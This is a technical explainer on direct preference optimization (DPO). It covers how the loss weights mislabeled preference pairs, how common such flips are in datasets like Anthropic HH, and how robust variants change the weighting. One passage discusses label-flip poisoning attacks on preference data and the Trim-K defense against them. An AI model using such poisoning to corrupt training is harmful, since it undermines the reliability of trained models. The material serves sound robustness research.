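# Why the DPO loss gives mislabeled preference pairs the most weight, and what other losses change

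## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and mislabeled pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to such judgments and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model against it. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the judgments, with an ordinary classification loss.

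Some of the judgments are wrong. An annotator may misread the prompt or click on the wrong response, and the dataset then lists the worse response as the better one. DPO handles such pairs poorly because it gives a pair more weight the more the model's scores contradict the label. Mislabeled pairs therefore keep a large weight while the weights of correctly labeled pairs shrink. Researchers have proposed other losses that weight mislabeled pairs differently.

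### From preferences to a loss

A *preference pair* consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label that marks one response as preferred. The response marked as preferred is $y_w$ (the "winner"), and the other is $y_l$.

DPO takes its account of where labels come from from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

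$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of one unit gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change it, and DPO relies on this.

In RLHF, the language model is a *policy* $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward minus a penalty:

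$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved away from that copy, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

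$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless. But $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and Bradley–Terry needs nothing except that difference. One can therefore read a reward off the policy itself. This is the *implicit reward*, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The *margin* of a pair is the implicit reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser, and the DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded label:

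$$g = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l), \qquad \ell(g) = -\log \sigma(g).$$

For example, let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose the recorded winner has a log-probability of −60 under the reference policy and −57 under the current policy. Its log-ratio is +3, so its implicit reward is 0.3. Suppose the recorded loser's log-probability has gone from −46 to −51, which gives a log-ratio of −5 and an implicit reward of −0.5. The margin is $0.3 - (-0.5) = 0.8$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.8) \approx 0.37$. The current policy still gives the loser a far higher probability than the winner (a log-probability of −51 against −57). The margin measures only how training has changed the two log-probabilities relative to the reference, so "the policy ranks the pair correctly" will always mean that the winner has the higher implicit reward.

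In this example, the log-ratios must differ by 8 to produce a margin of 0.8 when $\beta = 0.1$, but only by 1.6 when $\beta = 0.5$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from the reference before the loss levels off. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried both values in *ROPO*, a paper on one of the replacement losses, and found 0.1 best for dialogue and 0.5 best for summarization.

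### Flipped pairs

A *flipped pair*, or mislabeled pair, is one whose recorded label is the reverse of the correct one. Every other pair is *clean*. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2024) gives an example of a flipped pair from Anthropic HH, a public dataset in which people compared an assistant's replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. A user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks what else the assistant would recommend. The response recorded as preferred keeps discussing board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike and cooking together.

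The margin is positive when the policy's ranking matches the recorded label and negative when it doesn't, whether or not that label is right. Suppose the policy ranks a pair correctly with a margin of size $m$, which we call its *confidence*. Then $g = m$ if the pair is clean and $g = -m$ if its label was flipped. Flipping the label in the example above would change the margin to −0.8 and raise the loss from 0.37 to about 1.17. The two losses differ by exactly $m$, for any $m$. At the first step of training the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and flipped pairs have the same loss as clean ones, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

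The *flip rate* $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of flipped pairs in the training set. Liang and colleagues make the standard assumption that every label has the same probability, below one half, of being flipped at random. In ordinary classification, noise can also affect one class more than another, but this complication doesn't arise with preference pairs because swapping the order of the two responses swaps the class.

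The word "correct" is ambiguous here because a label under Bradley–Terry is a random draw. With a reward gap of one unit, the worse response wins 27% of the time without anybody making a mistake. Liang and colleagues apply their flips after this draw. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, call a label noisy whenever it contradicts the ranking by the true reward, so they count an unlucky draw as noise too. The algebra of the losses takes the correct label as given, so it works under either definition, but estimates of how many labels are wrong depend on which definition is used.

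### How many labels are wrong

A commonly cited estimate is that 20–40% of preference pairs are mislabeled. Gao and colleagues stated it in April 2024, and Liang and colleagues repeated it that year, citing them among others. Gao and colleagues did not count mislabeled pairs but collected noise rates from earlier papers: 19–37% for human annotators on MT-Bench (a set of test questions for chatbots), roughly 15–41% for labels written by language models, and 21–37% for labels from trained reward models. These are rates of disagreement with another judge, usually human and also fallible. If two judges each err independently on a share $e$ of the pairs, they disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of them, so disagreement of 20–40% would correspond to an error rate of about 11–28% for each. Judges probably err on the same difficult pairs, in which case the error rates are higher. Earlier agreement figures also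 imply disagreement within the 20–40% range. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists 77% agreement between researchers and labelers in a 2020 summarization project, and 72.6% among labelers in a 2022 instruction-following project.

Much of this disagreement involves ties. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which trained experts and outside annotators judged the same 209 pairs, with "same quality" as an allowed answer. The two groups gave the same answer on 70% of the pairs and opposite answers on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other picked a winner. When a dataset requires annotators to pick a winner, the labels for many of these ties are close to random.

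Three procedures have each put the share of mislabeled pairs in Anthropic HH at about 25%. Yeh and colleagues had three experienced members of their lab relabel 160 pairs by hand. The majority chose the response recorded as rejected in 25% of the pairs and "both are bad" in another 25%. This is the closest to a direct count, though with 160 pairs the sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model as the second judge, and its judgments differed from 25% of the labels in Anthropic HH and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. DPO gave better results with those labels reversed than with the originals, so most of the reversals were presumably correct.

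The remaining estimate comes from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025), which proposes Hölder-DPO, a loss meant to tolerate mislabeled pairs. The researchers trained Phi-2, a small language model, on the raw data with this loss. From the probabilities that the trained model gave to the recorded labels, they estimated that about 25% of the labels were flipped. The method's record on data with known flips is mixed. Its estimates were nearly perfect on Golden HH, a curated version of the same dataset in which the researchers had reversed up to 40% of the labels. On a movie-review task with 40% of the labels flipped, the default setting gave an estimate of 24%, and other settings of the method's tuning parameter gave estimates from 25% to 44%. The true rate in the raw data could therefore be well above 25%. When the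 researchers inspected the pairs that the method had removed, they often found harmful requests to which both responses supplied information. The label on such a pair is more arbitrary than reversed, and the pair probably belongs with the "both are bad" quarter of the hand-labeled sample.

Individual annotators are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched existing datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. Some of these gaps will be legitimate, because the prompts were similar but not identical.

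Some of this apparent noise is real disagreement rather than error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and mislabeling explained only 2% of the cases on which Yeh and colleagues' own annotators disagreed. The 25% for Anthropic HH is therefore best read as the share of labels that a second judge would reverse, which includes disagreements as well as errors.

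### Weights, outliers and influence

What a flipped pair does to the policy depends on its gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(g) = -\,w(g)\, \nabla_\theta\, g, \qquad w(g) = -\frac{d\ell}{dg}.$$

The vector $\nabla_\theta\, g$ gives the direction in parameter space that raises the recorded winner's probability relative to the recorded loser's. The *gradient weight* $w(g)$ scales the pair's update in that direction. Flipping the label reverses the direction and replaces $w(m)$ with $w(-m)$. The reversal happens under any loss that depends only on the margin, so the choice among such losses changes only the size of these two weights.

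Statisticians face a simpler version of this problem when they estimate the center of a list of numbers. For example, a list might contain four good measurements, 8, 9, 10 and 11, and a fifth that may be wrong. The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances, so each number pulls on it in proportion to its distance. The median minimizes the sum of absolute distances, so each number pulls with the same strength at any distance. With Tukey's biweight, another estimator, the pull grows with distance at first and then shrinks. In the version used here, a number at distance $d$ pulls with strength $d\,(1 - d^2/25)^2$ if $d$ is below 5, and not at all beyond that.

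| Fifth number | Mean | Median | Biweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 | 10.4 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 27.6 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 1000 | 207.6 | 10 | 9.5 |

The mean moves whenever the bad number does. The median stays at 10, a constant half unit above the 9.5 that the four good numbers would give on their own. The biweight returns to exactly 9.5.

The names for these behaviors also apply to preference pairs. A weight is *bounded* if it stays below a fixed ceiling however strongly the policy disagrees with the label, and *redescending* if it falls back to zero as the disagreement grows without limit. DPO's weight is bounded but does not redescend, as with the median.

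A drawback of redescending weights is that the result can depend on where the estimate starts. If the biweight starts at 100 instead of near the median of the same five numbers, the four good measurements lie more than 5 units away and get zero weight, so the estimate stays at 100. This happens because the weights depend only on distance from the current estimate, not on which measurements are good.

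The *influence function* measures how a small amount of contamination changes the fitted parameters. If a model is fitted to clean data mixed with a fraction $\varepsilon$ of contaminated data, the influence function is the derivative of the fitted parameters with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. For a mean $\mu$ and contamination at the value $z$, the fitted value is $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon z$, so the derivative is $z - \mu$, which grows without bound as $z$ moves away from $\mu$. For the median the influence stays bounded, and for the biweight it is zero once $z is far enough out. Fujisawa and colleagues apply this to DPO and its variants. They show that the part of the influence that depends on the flipped pairs is proportional to those pairs' average gradient at the clean optimum, so the weight $w$ matters here too. They call a loss redescending if this influence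 vanishes as the implicit reward of the response wrongly recorded as the loser goes to infinity. Because the derivative is taken at $\varepsilon = 0$, it describes very small amounts of contamination and may not describe a dataset that is a quarter contaminated.

The value 1000 is an outlier in the list of numbers from the start, but a flipped pair becomes one only as the policy learns to rank it correctly. Before training, its margin is zero, like every other pair's.

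## The logistic weight and why flipped pairs end up with most of it

DPO's gradient weight follows from its loss by the chain rule, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, goes through the steps. The derivative of $\log \sigma(g)$ is $\sigma'(g)/\sigma(g)$. The logistic function satisfies $\sigma'(g) = \sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))$, so the fraction reduces to $1 - \sigma(g)$, which equals $\sigma(-g)$. Therefore

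$$w(g) = -\frac{d}{dg}\big[-\log \sigma(g)\big] = 1 - \sigma(g) = \sigma(-g).$$

That leaves the gradient of the margin. The reference policy stays fixed during training, so its log-probabilities drop out on differentiation and only the policy's own remain:

$$\nabla_\theta\, g = \beta v, \qquad v = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

Together these give the gradient of one pair's loss, $-\beta\, \sigma(-g)\, v$. At three margins, the weight is:

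| Margin $g$ | Probability of the recorded label, $\sigma(g)$ | Weight, $\sigma(-g)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The weight is the probability that the policy gives to the opposite of the recorded label. Rafailov and colleagues describe it in their formula as "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", which assumes that the label is right. The weight depends only on the margin, so at a margin of −3 it is 0.95 whether the policy or the annotator has misjudged the pair. Liang and colleagues call this an "aggressive weighting strategy" and warn that it can amplify noise. When the labels are correct, the weighting is useful because it shifts training away from pairs that the policy has already learned. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make the model degenerate.

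### What a flip changes

Let $v$ be the direction for the correct label, and suppose the policy ranks the pair correctly with confidence $m$. If the pair is clean, its gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v$. A flip reverses $v$ without changing its length, so the gradient of the flipped pair is $+\beta\,\sigma(m)\,v$. Since $\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m) = 1$, the difference between the two is

$$\beta\,\sigma(m)\,v - \big(-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v\big) = \beta v.$$

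The confidence has dropped out. A flip shifts the gradient by exactly $\beta v$ at any confidence.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) builds a defense on this identity. The paper deals mainly with log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a linear function of the parameters apart from the normalizing term. For these policies, $v$ is the difference between two fixed feature vectors, so the size of the shift, $\beta\lVert v\rVert$, is known for every pair before training starts. The paper's method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs with the largest $\beta\lVert v\rVert$, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of labels an attacker could have flipped. Trim-K doesn't try to identify the flipped pairs, and it couldn't do so from $\beta\lVert v\rVert$, because flipping a label doesn't change that value.

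The theorem behind Trim-K does not show that trimming helps. By the identity, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient of ordinary DPO by at most the sum of the $K$ largest values divided by the number of pairs. The closed-form bound for Trim-K contains the same sum plus other terms, because removing clean pairs also changes the gradient. Yang and colleagues say that the theorem does not rank methods. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on the pairs with the largest values.

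The identity still holds at every step for a neural network, because the derivation uses only the chain rule. But $v$ changes with the parameters, so we can't compute the shifts in advance.

The constant shift $\beta v$ combines the loss of a pull in the right direction with a new pull in the wrong direction, and their proportions change during training. They are equal at $m = 0$, but at $m = 3$ the lost pull is 5% of the shift and the wrong pull is 95%.

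As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, every pair starts with a weight of 1/2. A flipped pair's weight can therefore only double, from 1/2 to at most 1, however confident the policy becomes. The clean pair's weight, meanwhile, goes to zero. The weight ratio is

$$\frac{w(-m)}{w(m)} = \frac{\sigma(m)}{\sigma(-m)} = e^{m}.$$

At $m = 3$, a flipped pair has about 20 times the weight of a clean one. Most of this imbalance comes from the clean pair's weight, which has fallen by a factor of 10.5 since the start of training, while the flipped pair's has risen by a factor of only 1.9.

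### The flipped share

Flipped pairs are a minority, so a higher weight per pair doesn't immediately give them most of the total. If all pairs have the same confidence, the flipped share is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)}{\varepsilon\,\sigma(m) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)} = \frac{\varepsilon\, e^{m}}{\varepsilon\, e^{m} + 1 - \varepsilon}.$$

Take 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are flipped:

| Confidence $m$ | Total weight of 800 clean pairs | Total weight of 200 flipped pairs | Flipped share |
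|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 215 | 146 | 40% |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 2 | 95 | 176 | 65% |
| 3 | 38 | 191 | 83% |

If 25% of pairs are flipped, as estimated for Anthropic HH, the flipped pairs would carry 50% of the total weight at a confidence of 1.1 and 87% at a confidence of 3.

The total weight in the example falls from 500 to 229. This drop may not slow training enough to limit the harm from the flipped pairs, because Adam, a common optimizer for language models, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which largely cancels a uniform shrinkage. The relative weights of the clean and flipped pairs still affect the direction of the update.

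The flipped share measures only weight, and pairs with different prompts may have quite different directions $v$. Two flipped pairs can partly cancel each other, or change parameters that no clean pair in the batch affects.

### Where training stops

The last two rows of the 1,000-pair example turn out to be unreachable in the simplest model of training. Suppose that all pairs share one direction, so that $v$ is the same vector for every correct label. The net pull toward the correct ranking is then proportional to

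$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon.$$

It is zero when $\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon$, which means

$$m = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

If 200 of 1,000 pairs are flipped, training stops at $m = \ln 4$. At that point each clean pair has weight 0.2 and each flipped pair has weight 0.8, so the gradients from the 800 clean pairs and the 200 flipped pairs cancel. The flipped pairs' share of the total weight reaches its maximum there, at 50%.

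*PORT* (2026) defines the *gradient bias* as the difference between the gradient on noisy data and the gradient on clean data. By the earlier identity, DPO's gradient bias with a shared direction is $\varepsilon\beta v$ throughout training. The clean gradient starts at $-\beta v/2$ and shrinks as the policy learns, and training stops when the clean gradient exactly cancels the bias.

At this point the policy still ranks every pair correctly, but less confidently than it would have without the flips. Liang and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for labels that were already random before any were flipped. If the better response wins with probability $P^*$ under Bradley–Terry, a policy that minimizes the DPO loss on noisy labels gives it the probability $P^* + (1 - 2P^*)\,\varepsilon$. Setting $P^* = 1$ gives $1 - \varepsilon$, the same stopping point. For a reward gap of one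 unit, $P^*$ is 73%, and flipping 20% of the labels lowers the fitted probability to 64% and the margin from 1 to 0.57.

Reweighting could in principle undo this. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives each of the two possible labels its own multiplier in the loss, and shows that the best margin is then the log-odds of the labels in the noisy data plus the logarithm of the ratio between the multipliers. To restore a margin of 1 in the example, the multiplier for the correct labels would need to be about 1.54 times as large as the one for the wrong labels. Choosing that ratio requires information about which labels are correct. The paper proposes learning the multipliers in an outer optimization, and proves that they recover the clean optimum under idealized conditions.

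Flipped pairs can get more than 50% of the total weight only if the model's confidence varies between pairs, which it does in practice. *Less is More* (2025) finds that the implicit reward margins in three preference datasets are concentrated around zero, with other pairs further out. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that DPO models trained only on clear preferences gave held-out ties a preference probability close to either 0 or 1, which means very large margins on pairs with no right answer. Adding ties to the training data moved these probabilities back toward one half. The formula predicts this for labels no better than a coin toss, since $\varepsilon = 1/2$ gives $m = \ln 1 = 0$.

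However, variation alone does not push the overall share above 50%. Suppose $v$ always points the same way but is three times as long for half of the pairs, so their margins grow three times as fast. Suppose also that 20% of the labels in each half are flipped. Training stops with a confidence of about 1.76 in the half with the longer $v$ and 0.59 in the other. Flipped pairs then have 59% of the weight in the first half, 31% in the second and 43% overall.

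With random flips and a log-linear policy, the flipped pairs' overall share of the weight at the optimum cannot exceed 50%. At that point, weight times confidence adds up to the same total for the flipped pairs as for the clean pairs. The flipped pairs' weight is mostly on pairs with high confidence, while the clean pairs' weight is mostly on pairs with low confidence, so the flipped pairs reach that total with less weight.

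The result is different if the flips fall mainly on pairs the policy is less confident about. Let $v$ be twice as long for the 800 clean pairs as for the 200 flipped ones. Training stops at a confidence of 2.26 for the clean pairs and 1.13 for the flipped pairs. The total weights are 76 and 151, so the flipped share is two thirds. This case is quite realistic, because annotators presumably make more mistakes when the two responses are close in quality. A flipped pair therefore always gets more weight than a clean pair of the same confidence, but flipped pairs get most of the whole dataset's weight only under some patterns of error.

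### The influence of a few flips

The formula for the stopping point applies to any flip rate but assumes a very simple model of the policy. A much more general policy can be analyzed with the influence function, though only for a very small number of flips. For DPO, the influence function is the flipped pairs' average gradient multiplied by the inverse of the loss's curvature at the clean optimum. As the policy's disagreement with the label grows indefinitely, the weight approaches 1, and Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that the influence stays bounded but has a non-zero limit. By this measure, a flipped pair still distorts the fitted parameters no matter how clearly the policy contradicts its label.

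The proof assumes that the curvature is positive in every direction at the clean optimum. It also assumes that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ has a length of at most some constant $C$ and doesn't change too abruptly as the parameters move. Then $v$ has a length of at most $2C$, and the influence is at most $2C$ divided by the smallest curvature. The limit is nonzero only if the average of $v$ over the flipped pairs also stays away from zero. The assumptions don't guarantee that, though it would be strange if it failed in practice.

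The assumption about curvature matters more. For a log-linear policy, a pair contributes curvature in proportion to $\sigma(g)\,(1 - \sigma(g))$, which approaches zero as the pair's margin grows. If the policy has large margins on the clean pairs, the loss is nearly flat around its optimum, so a small added gradient moves the policy a long way.

For the shared direction, if the clean optimum has margin $m$, the formula from Liang and colleagues implies that the margin falls at a rate of $e^{m} - e^{-m}$ per unit of $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. Flipping the first 1% of pairs therefore lowers the margin by about 0.02 when the reward gap is 1, and by about 0.2 when it is 3. In this model, the influence grows without limit as the reward gap grows, even though the weight never exceeds 1. If the better response always wins on clean data, the optimum lies at infinity and the formula doesn't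 apply.

So DPO's influence is bounded only as long as other data keep the curvature high. Yang and colleagues need a similar condition for their own guarantees, so they assume the parameters stay within a fixed distance of the reference policy's.

### How $\beta$ sets the confidence

Everything so far depends on $m$, and the margin is $\beta$ times the *log-ratio gap*, the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. The same change in the policy's probabilities can therefore mean very different weights. Take a pair whose log-ratio gap is 20 in favor of the better response:

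| $\beta$ | Confidence $m$ | Multiplier of $v$ if clean, $\beta\sigma(-m)$ | Multiplier of $v$ if flipped, $\beta\sigma(m)$ | Weight ratio $e^m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0045 | 0.0055 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.088 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.00002 | 0.50 | 22,000 |

At $\beta = 0.01$ the clean and flipped pairs have almost equal weight, whereas at $\beta = 0.5$ the clean pair has almost none. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which a larger $\beta$ increases the gradient of pairs that the policy ranks against the label and decreases that of pairs it already fits well. The decrease for well-fitted pairs occurs only once the margin exceeds about 1.28. Below that, their gradient grows with $\beta$ because the factor $\beta$ in front grows faster than the weight shrinks, as happens to the clean pair between $\beta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

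DPO's stopping point is a margin that doesn't depend on $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ doesn't make DPO robust to flipped pairs. With 20% of pairs flipped, this margin is 1.39, which corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 139 at $\beta = 0.01$, 14 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.8 at $\beta = 0.5$. Whether the policy reaches that gap depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

### Margins in real training runs

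Published training logs indicate which confidences occur. The most detailed log is for *zephyr-7b-beta*, a chat model with 7 billion parameters that Hugging Face trained with DPO for three epochs (passes through the data) on responses that GPT-4 had ranked. There are also results for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* and *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.2*. The first two values of $\beta$ below follow from how much the logged rewards change with the log-probabilities, and the third is in the model's name.

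| Run | $\beta$ | Average margin on held-out pairs | Log-ratio gap | Weight ratio at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, one epoch | 0.01 | 0.66 | 66 | 1.9 |
| *zephyr-7b-beta*, after epoch 1 | 0.1 | 1.42 | 14 | 4.1 |
| the same, after epoch 2 | 0.1 | 2.38 | 24 | 11 |
| the same, after epoch 3 | 0.1 | 3.80 | 38 | 45 |
| *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.2* | 0.2 | 4.11 | 21 | 61 |

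The remaining run, *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, ended with an average margin of 1.00, which gives a weight ratio of 2.7. The 22,000-fold ratio is therefore unusual, since ordinary confidences fall between about 0.7 and 4.

These averages understate the typical confidence because they include negative margins. In each run, the final policy contradicted about a quarter of the held-out labels, because either the label or the policy was wrong. A pair with a negative margin has a loss greater than the margin's absolute value, so negative margins can lower the average margin by at most the average logged loss. For *zephyr-7b-beta*, the average absolute margin must therefore have been between 1.4 and 2.5 after the first epoch and between 3.8 and 5.3 after the third.

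Held-out pairs show how a policy treats labels it hasn't trained on, but its loss on the training pairs can be very different. In the log of *zephyr-7b-beta*, the training loss stayed around 0.5 for most of the first epoch, when every pair was new. It fell to 0.09 at the start of the second epoch and to about 0.01 in the third, while the held-out loss rose from 0.53 at the end of the first epoch to 0.75.

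With a loss of 0.01, almost no flipped pairs can still have large weights. If 20% of the training labels had contradicted the policy at a confidence of 3, those pairs alone would have brought the average loss to about 0.6. So by the third epoch the policy had fitted nearly all of the recorded labels, including any wrong ones. A flipped pair that the policy has memorized has a positive margin and a small weight, like a clean one. The ratio $e^m$ applies before memorization, mainly in the first epoch, when the policy's margin on each pair depends on what it has learned from the others.

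## What flipped labels do to a DPO-trained model

Models trained with DPO on real datasets get clearly worse as the flip rate rises. The large weight on flipped pairs would do little damage if the flips were random and the data unlimited, because DPO would still learn to prefer the better response in each pair. The decline on real datasets comes from factors that this idealized case leaves out.

### With unlimited data, the ranking survives

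The formula from Liang and colleagues for what DPO learns from noisy labels takes only a few lines to derive. Let $P^*$ be the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ before any flips. The recorded label favors $y_1$ either because the annotator preferred $y_1$ and no flip occurred, or because the annotator preferred $y_2$ and a flip reversed the label. The share of recorded labels that favor $y_1$ is therefore

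$$q = P^*(1-\varepsilon) + (1-P^*)\,\varepsilon = P^* + (1-2P^*)\,\varepsilon.$$

If the policy gives $y_1$ a probability $p$ of winning, the average DPO loss on this pair is $-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative, $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = q$, so DPO learns the recorded label frequency $q$ instead of the true preference probability $P^*$. For example, if $P^* = 0.9$ and 20% of labels are flipped, DPO learns $0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.74$.

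Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the flips do:

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\big(P^* - \tfrac12\big).$$

Random flips multiply the preference probability's distance from one half by $1-2\varepsilon$. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $q$ stays on the same side of one half as $P^*$, so random flips alone don't teach DPO the wrong ranking of a pair. Even with 40% of labels flipped, the policy in the example would prefer $y_1$ with probability 0.58.

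DPO ends up at 0.74 because the larger weight on the minority labels offsets the greater number of majority labels at that point, as it does at the stopping point in the simpler model. This is desirable if the minority labels reflect a real preference, but if they are mistakes, the policy favors the majority response too weakly.

In the example, the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio gap between the two responses falls from 22 to 10.5, so the policy moves about half as far from the reference. Training on clean labels with a $\beta$ about twice as large would have the same effect. Lowering $\beta$ could roughly compensate for the flips, but not exactly, because they shrink margins by different factors. With 20% flips, a margin near zero keeps 60% of its size, while no margin can exceed the earlier stopping point of 1.39.

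### Limited data and shared parameters

Most preference datasets have a single label per pair, so a frequency of 74% exists only across many similar pairs. Suppose the policy effectively takes a majority vote over five similar pairs, each with $P^* = 0.9$. The majority is wrong 0.9% of the time without flips and 11% of the time when 20% of labels are flipped.

More data reduces this error, but the amount needed grows quickly with the flip rate $\varepsilon$. Flips multiply the signal by $1-2\varepsilon$, while sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. For pairs that are close in quality, matching the reliability of unflipped labels therefore takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels: 2.8 times as many at 20% flips, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%.

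The derivation also minimizes the loss for each pair separately, as if the policy could set every pair's probability independently. Suppose one prompt has four responses A, B, C and D, with true rewards 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 0, and the dataset compares A with D, B with C, and C with D. On clean data, DPO would recover the reward gaps of 3, 1 and 1.5. With 20% flips and unlimited data, it fits gaps of 1.22, 0.57 and 0.80 instead. This puts A 1.22 above D and B $0.57 + 0.80 = 1.37$ above D. The policy still orders every pair in the dataset correctly, but it wrongly ranks B above A, two responses the dataset never compares directly.

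A dataset with one pair per prompt contains no such chains, but similar errors can still occur because the policy computes all its margins from the same parameters. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) analyzes a model whose margins are a linear function of a pair's features. In that model, plain DPO finds the right direction when the flips are independent of the features and the features have a symmetric distribution.

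### Flips that concentrate on some prompts

If the flip rate varies between prompts, the shrinkage formula applies with each prompt's own rate, which can exceed one half. Suppose 10% of prompts have a flip rate of 80% and the rest have a flip rate of 5%. Only 12.5% of all labels are wrong, but on the affected prompts a true preference probability of 0.9 becomes 0.26 in the labels. DPO learns the wrong ranking on those prompts, and more data with the same flip rates makes that outcome more certain.

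*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models flips whose probability depends on the pair in this way. *PORT* tests a noise model in which flips become more likely as the two responses get closer in quality, but the probability never exceeds one half, so the better response still wins on average. A bias that most annotators share, such as favoring longer responses, could push the flip rate above one half on prompts where the shorter response is better, and so reverse the ranking.

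Luo and colleagues simulated random flips and flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Because they knew the true parameters, they could measure the relative error of the fitted parameters and the angle between the fitted and true directions. They also tested rDPO, a corrected loss that uses the flip rate to cancel the average effect of the flips. The figures below are averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

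| Training | Relative error, random flips | Angle, random flips | Angle, flips tied to a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| DPO on flipped labels | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.591 |
| rDPO on flipped labels | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.592 |

Under random flips, rDPO removes about a third of DPO's relative error by restoring the lost strength of the preferences. It does not improve their direction, so the angle stays at 0.383 radians (about 22 degrees), compared with 9 degrees for correct labels. Most of that difference is probably due to limited data. When the flips depend on a feature, the angle grows to about 34 degrees, and rDPO does not reduce it.

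### Memorized flips

A policy with enough parameters can also fit the labels of individual pairs. The loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows, so the loss on a flipped pair is lowest at complete confidence in the wrong answer. The pair's own loss never moves the policy back toward 0.74.

If a flipped pair's margin falls from 0 to −2 while the policy learns from other pairs, its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If the policy then memorizes the wrong label and the margin rises to +4, the weight falls to 0.02. The weight falls because the policy has learned the error, not because the pair has become harmless. If the policy memorizes every pair to the same margin, flipped pairs' share of the total weight returns to $\varepsilon$, its value before training.

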